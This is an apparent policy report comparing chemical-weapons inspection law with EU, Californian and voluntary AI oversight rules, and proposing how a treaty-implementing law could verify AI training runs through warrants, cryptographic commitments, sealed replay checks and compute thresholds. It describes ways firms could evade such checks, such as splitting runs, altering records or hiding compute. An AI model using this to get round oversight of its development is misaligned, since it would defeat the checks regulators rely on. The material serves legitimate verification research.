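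| FBI escort (303) | Nothing directly, but each visit needs more staff | Required at industrial inspections | None documented |
| Closed records (304) | Inspectors need a treaty ground to see eight kinds of data | Unknown | None documented |
| Ban on sending samples abroad (304) | Foreign laboratories cannot check American samples | In force, but no published case of an industrial sample that needed to leave | India adopted a similar ban |
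| Administrative warrants (305) | An owner can refuse entry until a judge approves it | No published case | None documented |
| Criminal warrants (305) | A challenge inspection can fail for lack of probable cause | No, because no state appears to have requested a challenge inspection | None documented |
| President's power to refuse (307) | Any inspection can be stopped | No known use | Critics say it sets a bad example; India has a narrower power |
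| Limits for mixtures (402) | Fewer plants have to declare | Yes, every year | Some plants are exempt, but nobody has published a number |
| Exemption for by-products in waste (403) | Fewer organic chemicals count towards a declaration | Yes, every year | None documented, though critics feared that inspectors would lose a simple way to take samples |
| Secrecy of business information (404) | Nothing, since the OPCW still receives what the treaty requires | Applies automatically | None documented |

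## Confidentiality and inspection rules AI firms face today

No treaty appears to give international inspectors access to AI firms, so no country has yet needed a law like the US Act to govern such inspections. But AI developers already have to disclose some of their work to officials, under rules that a future implementing law would have to build on or replace. The European Union has gone furthest. Its officials can demand access to a model and, since the summer of 2026, enter some firms' premises. In the United States, California's law mostly covers what firms must publish and report, while the White House has relied on a voluntary accord.

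### Requests for documents

The EU's AI Act treats AI models separately from the products built on them, which it calls "AI systems". In a chatbot, for example, the model writes the answers, and the system is the whole product people use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Its AI Office does most of this work and has had enforcement powers over these companies since August 2026.

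Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without knowing what a model can do and how the firm trained it. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that providers must draw up about their models and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose, deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A firm's lawyers may reply for it, but the firm remains responsible for what they send.

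Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets. The US Act, by contrast, closes research data to chemical inspectors unless the Convention requires access.

### Evaluations of a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a firm's model after consulting a board of member state representatives. It can do so if the firm's answers leave it unable to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Neither ground requires evidence that the firm has broken the law. In this respect, these tests are like routine chemical inspections, although the AI Office does not choose firms at random.

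The European Commission may request access through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests to software, or by other technical means. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows this access to include source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The access can match or exceed that of the firm's own employees. The Commission must specify what it wants and by when, and the firm may not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

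The AI Office might want to know whether a model would help someone plan a cyberattack if its safeguards failed. Tests through the public API might show only that the safeguards work. Experts with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing and then test it. The firm would worry about handing over the weights, because anyone who copied them would have the model.

The regulation doesn't specify where the experts must use the weights. The firm could offer a room and its own computers, and the Commission could accept if the experts could do the whole evaluation there. This would avoid the main problem with the American ban on sending samples abroad, because the analysts would still be independent of the firm. But they would need a way to check that the firm had loaded the right model.

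The European Commission may also require the firm to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity where needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A firm that could read the logs might learn the test questions and train its model to pass. But without logs, it would be harder for the firm to prove that an evaluator had copied something. At chemical plants, by contrast, the host may photocopy the inspectors' notebooks.

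The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must assess their information security and consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The firm can object that an expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria, but the Commission makes the decision, whereas the President makes it for chemical inspections in the United States.

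The Commission can fine a firm that refuses access. But Article 92 does not let officials come in and take the weights, so a rich firm might prefer to pay the fine, much as a factory owner in Japan could pay the fine for keeping out chemical inspectors. The Commission has a stronger threat in urgent cases. It can order a firm to keep a model off the EU market if it provisionally finds that the firm has broken the Act and sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests.

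### Who else sees the firm's secrets

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential. Recital 167, in the Act's preamble, lists trade secrets, confidential business information, national security interests and classified information among the things they must protect. Article 78 also requires authorities to request only data they strictly need and to delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that protects it.

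Margoni and King (2026) explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that the Act sends more sensitive information to narrower audiences. Authorities receive sensitive information and must keep it confidential, companies that build on a model get separate information for that purpose, and the public gets a summary of the content used to train the model.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that firms might abuse this protection to obstruct the Act's transparency rules, by claiming secrecy for basic facts about how their systems work. The European Commission's procedure in cases that could end in a fine should discourage this. The Commission can require a firm to justify its claims document by document and to supply a redacted version. If the firm doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not secret.

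If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, the firm has one week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least another week before disclosing anything. This gives the firm little time to ask a court to intervene, whereas a chemical firm in the United States normally gets 30 days' notice.

These disputes matter most when the Commission's evidence against one company comes from a rival. The accused company needs to see the evidence to defend itself, but the documents may describe how the rival trains its models. The Commission's main solution is to show the full documents only to named lawyers, economic advisers and technical experts from outside the accused company, who must not pass on what they read. If one of them joins that company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it, they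 must tell the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have the documents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers.

### Entry to premises

Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act do not mention a power to enter buildings. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, created that power for AI systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

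The new Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. This would normally include a developer that offers a chatbot based on its own model. The article also covers AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some other systems, including those that police forces, border agencies and banks provide.

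Officials may enter the firm's premises, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files for as long as necessary for the inspection. They can also inspect remotely. The European Commission's Article 74, which contains some of the powers the AI Office has taken over, allows access to source code under specific conditions.

The power has two large gaps. It applies only to premises in the EU, so officials could enter a developer's office in Dublin but not its data centre in Texas. It also covers products rather than training, so a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only in its own American laboratory would probably have nothing for the AI Office to inspect. Officials also have fewer rules to check for now, because most of the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028.

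The European Union's AI Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a violation before it can open a formal investigation. But it can use its powers before then, apparently including inspections. The law of the member state determines whether it needs a judge's permission to enter a firm's premises.

If a firm obstructs an AI Office inspection, national authorities must help the inspectors, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge to authorize forced entry, the judge must promptly check that it would be neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask what the AI Office suspects and why, but may not demand information from its file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

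This test is much easier to meet than the probable cause the US Act requires for a challenge inspection, because the AI Office could explain its suspicion without producing the documents behind it. The European rule is closer to the French law on challenge inspections and broadly follows Faiza Patel King's advice on warrants.

If a firm refuses an inspection that the AI Office has ordered by decision, it faces a penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses. For a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, compared with the $25,000 penalty in the original US Act.

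The AI Office may use the information it collects only to apply the AI Act. This protects firms better than the US Act, which has a broad exception for law enforcement.

Article 75a is the closest existing counterpart to an international inspection of an AI firm, because the officials work for the EU and not for the country they enter. But EU members already accept the rulings of a shared court that can settle disputes over an inspection. The parties to a worldwide AI treaty would have no such court unless they created one.

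### American state laws

In September 2025, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)). It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a yearly account of how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the account must cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 therefore covers activity that Article 75a would probably miss, though through a written account rather than a visit.

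Under SB 53, a developer redacts its own documents, and nobody has to approve the redactions in advance. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the developer may remove material from its transparency reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the removed material. It must also keep the full text for five years, so the attorney general could look for unjustified redactions in a later lawsuit.

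Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the public can't obtain these reports through the state's public records law. The office and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. They must first consider the risk to trade secrets and security, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But they may still share a report after considering that risk, so a developer can't be sure that its report will stay in one office.

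Under SB 53, large developers must disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they may answer that none did. Legal summaries of the law describe no right for officials to enter a developer's premises. A state that created such a right would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, so officials would normally need consent or an administrative warrant to enter.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. The Illinois audits will add more if auditors can read the passages that a developer removes before publication, because auditors who see only the public version can check whether it is consistent but not whether it is true.

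### Voluntary promises

Two commitments from September 2026 could bring outsiders into American AI companies sooner. On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Evaluators based inside a company could see much more than visitors do, including decisions about a model that is still in training. But a public pledge alone gives them no legal right to see a particular file. Their access and their freedom to publish depend on what they agree with the company. If they need the company's approval to publish, the company could keep a serious finding from governments and the public.

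On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, NDTV Profit reported. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo, but the appointment did not make the accord legally binding.

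### Who looks, what firms withhold and who decides

European firms can expect the regulator to keep their secrets from competitors, but they can't cite secrecy to refuse it access. SB 53 mainly protects secrets from the public, and the firm initially decides what to redact from the documents it publishes. Under the voluntary arrangements, confidentiality and access depend on terms that the firms help to set.

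| Rule | Who looks | What the firm may withhold | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The AI Office and experts whom the Commission appoints | Nothing merely because it is a trade secret | The Commission, subject to the EU courts |
| EU rules for systems built on a firm's own model | AI Office officials, who may enter premises in the EU | Nothing merely because it is a trade secret | A national judge on the use of force, where national law requires one, and the Court of Justice on legality |
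| California's SB 53 | The public, and state officials for incident reports | Trade secrets and security-sensitive material in published documents | The firm at first, then a court if the attorney general sues |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders whom the firm admits | Whatever its agreement with them allows | Whoever the agreement names |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Whatever the auditor's terms allow | No court, since the accord is not binding |

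## What an implementing law for an AI treaty would have to settle

Researchers have published several plans for verifying a treaty on AI development, but these focus on what the treaty should require and which technology could verify compliance, rather than on the domestic law that would give inspectors access to firms. Ideas for that law have to come mostly from experience with chemical weapons inspections. Some of these ideas would work poorly for AI, because anyone with access to a model can copy it in minutes, and a training run can finish before a judge has reviewed a request for an inspection.

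### What inspectors would need to see

The strictest plan is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people.

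*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, studies how states could check rules on models, data and code at projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It leaves the choice of rules to governments. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

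MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier research lists three things to check: where the chips are, whether they are being used for large-scale training, and the results of tests on the models. The table shows the evidence these checks would need. The proposals treat most of this evidence as sensitive, but the judgements in the right-hand column are inferences.

| Evidence | What the proposals ask for | Is it a trade secret? |
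|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Scher and colleagues want the location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of the chips, updated every 90 days | Partly. Outsiders can see the largest sites, but exact numbers show rivals how much a firm can train |
| Data-centre activity | Baker and colleagues suggest power meters and devices that intercept data passing between chips | Usually. It can reveal customers and working methods |
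| Training records | Scher and colleagues want all the code and data, and an estimate of the compute, before a run starts | Yes. They show how the firm builds its models |
| Model weights | Scher and colleagues want copies saved during training, and the finished model, on request | Yes, and usually the most valuable one |

Some proposals would require less inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests visiting only the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. Such visits would reveal very little about how a firm trains its models, but they would be useful only if the remote monitoring worked.

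The US Act bars inspectors from seeing research data unless the treaty requires access. At an AI firm, research data could include the training code, the logs and most of the other records inspectors would want. An AI treaty would therefore have to name the records inspectors can see, or a similar clause in national law could block access to nearly all of them.

### Entry

An American AI firm could probably insist on a warrant before an inspection. The Supreme Court exempts closely regulated industries from the warrant requirement, but in a 2015 case about hotel registers it counted only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. AI developers mostly have to publish and report information, and American officials do not routinely visit them.

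The implementing law might itself remove the need for a warrant. If firms had to register their chips every 90 days and get approval for each large run, the government would be regulating them about as closely as it regulates quarries. Scher and colleagues point out that two federal inspectors are based at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector on site, but those inspectors are American officials, not international ones. A court might also hesitate to let Congress avoid the warrant requirement by heavily regulating a new industry, so it would be safer to write the law assuming that firms can demand a warrant.

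Whether the warrant would arrive in time depends on the size of the data centre. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, would take 7.3 days to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in about 28 hours. If inspectors had to give 120 hours' notice, as they do for a Schedule 3 chemical plant, they would be far too late to stop that run. The delay would matter much less for the months-long projects that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

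A firm could also change its records while it waited for the judge. Cryptographic commitments would make this easier to detect. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it no longer matches the file if somebody changes them. If the firm hands over commitments during the run, inspectors can later check that the records they see are the originals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this for all traffic in and out of a data centre. The firm would later have to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic.

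Commitments cannot show that a record was true in the first place, and they cannot stop an illegal run. But they would reduce how much evidence inspectors lose when a warrant arrives a week late.

The firm's best argument for requiring a warrant is that a warrant limits what inspectors may look at. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve any run above 10²² FLOP. An American firm would not want the Chinese inspectors to read the code for its next product, and a judge could confine them to the run in question. The drawback is that the chips may keep running during the legal dispute.

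A law could address this with two kinds of warrant. Once a year, a judge would approve cameras, power meters and regular visits at each large data centre, using neutral criteria like those for chemical plants. Inspecting a particular run would require a second warrant, which the judge would have to grant or refuse within 24 hours. The firm would have to preserve its records once it received notice. If the judge missed the deadline, the run would pause until the judge decided.

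The pause would be expensive. At the 2025 prices Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. If they last four years, an idle day wastes about $210,000 of chips. The government could reimburse the firm if the run turned out to be legal, which would give officials a reason not to request pauses carelessly. The law should tie the pause to the missed deadline, not to the firm's refusal, because a court might otherwise see it as a penalty for demanding a warrant.

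Challenge inspections need a different test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes them, modeled on the OPCW's, for sites suspected of exceeding compute limits, and Scher and colleagues would require access within 24 hours. American prosecutors would struggle to show probable cause that quickly, especially if the suspicion came from another country's spies. Australia's test for chemical sites is whether entry is reasonably necessary for the inspection. That would be much more practical, but American courts might not accept it for a search that could lead to a prosecution.

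### Evidence that leaves the country

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty rule that would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility. This resembles the American ban on sending chemical samples abroad, but because the rule would be in the treaty itself, a national law could repeat it without breaching the treaty.

The ban is also easier to defend for model weights than for chemicals.

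| | Chemical sample | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief would gain | Clues about how a firm makes its product | The product itself |
| After the test | The laboratory returns what it has not used | Nobody can be sure that no copy remains |
| Proof that it is the right item | Seals, a signed list and a duplicate | A commitment made during training |
| Getting a second opinion | Another laboratory tests part of the sample | Other experts can run tests on the same computers |

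This argument does not cover power readings, commitments or test results, which reveal far less than the weights do. Other governments need some of this information to check the inspectors' conclusions. A sensible law would keep weights, code and training data in the country and expressly allow other digital information to be sent abroad.

Instead of allowing export, the law could require testing at accredited laboratories inside the country. A government institute, for example, could test the model and report to the treaty body. But the tester would then belong to the state being inspected, as it would if Lawrence Livermore were asked to clear an American chemical plant. Harack and colleagues call checks through domestic institutions "indirect verification", and expect inspected states, but not inspecting states, to prefer them.

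One proposal, sealed computation, would let inspectors test a firm's model without seeing it and without showing the firm the secret parts of their tests. During training, the firm's data centre would produce cryptographic commitments to its code, data and model. The firm would later send the encrypted originals to a data centre that both governments have inspected and jointly guard. The computers there would check the originals against the commitments, run the inspectors' tests, release only the results and delete the data.

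Harack and colleagues think a neutral country may be the best place for this data centre. A law copied from the American sample ban would forbid that, because the weights, even if encrypted, would have to cross a border. Congress could exempt the neutral site. Alternatively, the treaty could use "trusted clusters", Baker and colleagues' term for small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. A cluster could sit inside the firm's building, though the host government could still seize it.

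*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how sealed computers could check a training run without repeating all of it. They load the recorded state of part of the model from some point in training and confirm that it matches its commitment. Then they repeat the next few training steps and compare the results with the firm's records. The check fails if the results differ by more than a set tolerance.

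Inspectors need the tolerance because identical training steps can produce slightly different numbers. *OVIG* (2026) explains that exact replay is hard in the optimised systems firms use, and that trusted hardware is open to some attacks. The tolerance must therefore be wide enough to allow innocent differences but too narrow for a cheat to exploit.

Inspectors do not need to check every step. If a firm has falsified a tenth of its records and inspectors replay 20 randomly chosen stretches, they have about an 88 percent chance of picking at least one false stretch. With 40, the chance is almost 99 percent. This assumes that replaying a false stretch always exposes it, which is optimistic.

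Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a neutral data centre faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution, so the law should not depend on such a centre. It could require supervised inspection at the firm's site at first, then switch to sealed computation once both sides have tested it. It should also specify what happens if a trusted cluster fails a security test. The US Act has no such provision for its two chemical laboratories.

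### Refusal on security grounds

Some AI firms serve defence ministries as well as ordinary customers, possibly from the same building. A President with a power like the one in section 307 could refuse an inspection of the whole building because a few of its computers held military data.

A firm with defence contracts has good reason to want some exemption, since it could lose those contracts if it couldn't keep foreign inspectors away from classified work. But even a small exemption could be dangerous. If the defence ministry rented 1,000 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s and the law exempted only those, they could still complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 12 days.

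Scher and colleagues suggest using more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. If these measures cannot show that the chips are complying, the chips must be switched off. They concede that other members may find this special treatment unfair. They explain that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does. The ministry could therefore keep its data secret and let inspectors check that its chips were joined by slow cables.

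Harack and colleagues propose housing military computers whose location is secret in shipping-container data centres, an idea they call highly speculative. Both sides would inspect the hardware, and the military would then move the container wherever it liked while sensors inside kept reporting that nobody had tampered with it. If the reports stopped, the military would have to return the container for inspection. An opponent might still locate it, for example by setting off a small earthquake and seeing when the sensors recorded the shock.

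An implementing law could allow a refusal on these terms:

- It covers named rooms or machines, not a whole firm or site.
- A senior official gives the treaty body written reasons within 12 hours, with any classified details in a restricted annex.
- The government offers other evidence within 48 hours, such as power readings or a check of the cables.
- The machines stay off, or on slow connections, until the treaty body accepts the evidence.

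The last condition matters most, because it discourages a government from refusing only to gain time. It would be hard to apply to computers that the armed forces were using in a war, and a government would probably insist on an exception for those computers.

The treaty's own voting rule could undermine these provisions. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection needs the agreement of every member of an executive council, which would at first consist of only the United States and China. The draft does not appear to exclude the inspected state from the vote, so either country could block an inspection of itself without giving a reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives the accused state no vote. An American law for the AI treaty would hardly need an equivalent of section 307, which lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national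 security grounds, because the United States would already have a veto.

### Thresholds

A law that sets a threshold of 10²² FLOP also has to specify which computation to add up. The table applies the threshold in three ways to four invented companies. For sites and firms, the total covers one year of computation.

| Company | Largest run | Largest site total | Firm total | Covered per run? | Per site? | Per firm? |
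|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder spreads one run over five sites | 4 × 10²² | 8 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²² | Yes | No | Yes |
| Birch does 20 runs at one site | 6 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²³ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar does one run at each of four sites | 6 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²² | No | No | Yes |
| Dogwood rents one site to 30 small firms, which do one run each | 10²¹ | 3 × 10²² | None of its own | No | Yes | No |

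Counting by site leaves out Alder, which has done the largest training run, and includes Dogwood, which has trained nothing. Counting by firm covers the three companies that train models, but Birch and Cedar could avoid being covered by setting up subsidiaries unless the law counted each corporate group as one firm.

Firms have a strong case for counting by run. They can estimate the size of a run before it starts, whereas under a yearly total, dozens of harmless experiments could together trigger a reporting duty late in the year. But counting by run makes verification harder, because a firm can split its training. It might train a model with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, save it, and call the next 9 × 10²¹ a new run. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines later training as a separate run and does not expressly add successive runs together.

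A law could count by run but add up all the training that goes into one model, including the training of any earlier model it was built from. If a firm's yearly total passed the threshold but no single model did, the firm would only have to file a short summary. That would give inspectors a reason to look at Birch without making it report every experiment.

The threshold matters as much as the counting rule. Two thousand H100s running for 90 days, near the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues study, would do about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 1,500 times the 10²² threshold. A law written for the projects they study would cover only large developers, while one written for the MIRI draft could reach a start-up with half a million dollars' worth of chips.

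Any compute threshold will also become outdated. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade. If that continued for another five years, training compute would grow about a thousandfold, and a threshold meant for the leading developers would cover many ordinary firms. But better methods let developers get the same abilities from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

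Congress should therefore not fix the threshold in a statute, as it did with the Schedule 3 mixture limit. The MIRI draft would let the head of the treaty's technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The Commerce Department took six months to write its chemical regulations, so an emergency threshold could expire before it applied to any American firm. Congress could let officials adopt a new threshold within days and keep the right to cancel it by vote. Firms would have less certainty, but they would know who could change the threshold and how quickly.

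### Paying for a leak

The US Act requires a firm to give a year's notice before it files a claim in the Court of Federal Claims. That would be too long for an AI firm whose model weights had leaked, because the model could lose most of its value in that time. No court order would recover every copy. The weights might also reach criminals, and paying the firm would not undo the harm they caused.

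*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research suggesting that theft of model weights may be somewhat easier to notice because the largest models take up terabytes. Inspectors would have to notice it quickly on a connection of 25 gigabits a second, which could send out a one-terabyte model in a little over five minutes, whereas a connection of 10 megabits a second would take about nine days. The slower connection would be enough for inspectors who only need to send out test results, so the law could require one in any room where they work with weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, suggests that both sides could monitor the data centre's outgoing traffic to guard against theft.

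The American rule on proof, which lets a firm use the timing of a rival's product as evidence of theft, would work badly for AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind the American leaders, so a similar model might well appear soon after an inspection without any theft. Comparing the two models' weights would provide much better evidence, although a thief could disguise a copy by training it further.

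A log of what each inspector opened would help both the firm and the government. Firms would like to keep the log themselves, but that would reveal the inspectors' tests to them, which is why the European Commission can have logging turned off. A neutral body could instead keep the log sealed unless the firm made a credible claim that an inspector had leaked its information. If the log showed that an inspector had opened the leaked material, the government would have to disprove the claim. Otherwise, the firm would have to prove it.

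The inspected firm's own government should probably pay first, because the firm has no choice about the inspection and cannot easily sue a foreign state or an international body. Within a few weeks, the government could pay the firm the documented cost of training the model. It could leave the rest of the claim to a court and recover the money from a fund to which all the treaty's members contribute. Taxpayers might then pay for thefts by ordinary hackers, which is another reason to keep the log.

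A compensation clause would also have to cover disclosures that the treaty permits. The MIRI draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Another article stops governments from getting models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but it does not mention training methods or monitoring data. An American firm's information could therefore reach Beijing without anybody breaking a rule. Section 103 of the US Act shifts the burden of proof only for unauthorised disclosures, so a similar clause would give the firm little help. A better treaty would let the technical body share its conclusions and hold back the firm's data.

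### Checking a declared training run

Suppose an American firm trains a model on 400 H100s at a private data centre. It has declared a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is half the limit in the MIRI draft and should take about 15 days. But the power meters show that the chips worked at full load for 30 days, long enough to pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The firm says it used the chips for the other 15 days to answer customers' questions, and the inspectors ask to check.

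Under a law with the drafting choices suggested above, the firm must preserve its records as soon as it receives notice. In this example, it refuses consent because its code contains an unpublished training method. Twenty hours later, a judge signs a warrant for the saved copies of the model, the training log and the record of customers' questions. The warrant does not cover the firm's research on its next model.

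The Defense Department rents another 40 chips in the same building. The government refuses in writing to give the inspectors access to these chips, but it supplies their power readings and lets the inspectors confirm that the cables are too slow for training. The inspection of the other 400 chips goes ahead.

On the third day, the inspectors pick 20 stretches of the training run at random. The weights stay in the building, where sealed computers check the commitments and replay each stretch. All 20 match within the tolerance.

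The sealed computers then replay a sample of the answers to customers. The records account for 13 of the remaining 15 days, and the firm can't explain the other two. In two days, 400 H100s could do about 7 × 10²² FLOP. Even added to the declared run, that is well under the 10²⁴ limit, but it is seven times the amount a firm has to report. The inspectors can tell other governments that the firm probably stayed within the limit but may have done a second, undeclared run. They can ask for the records of those two days under the same warrant.

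Under a law copied from the US Act, the judge would probably also have granted a warrant. But the firm could have argued that its training log was research data, and the President could have kept the inspectors out of the whole building because of the 40 defence chips. Other governments would then have known only that 400 chips had run for 30 days.
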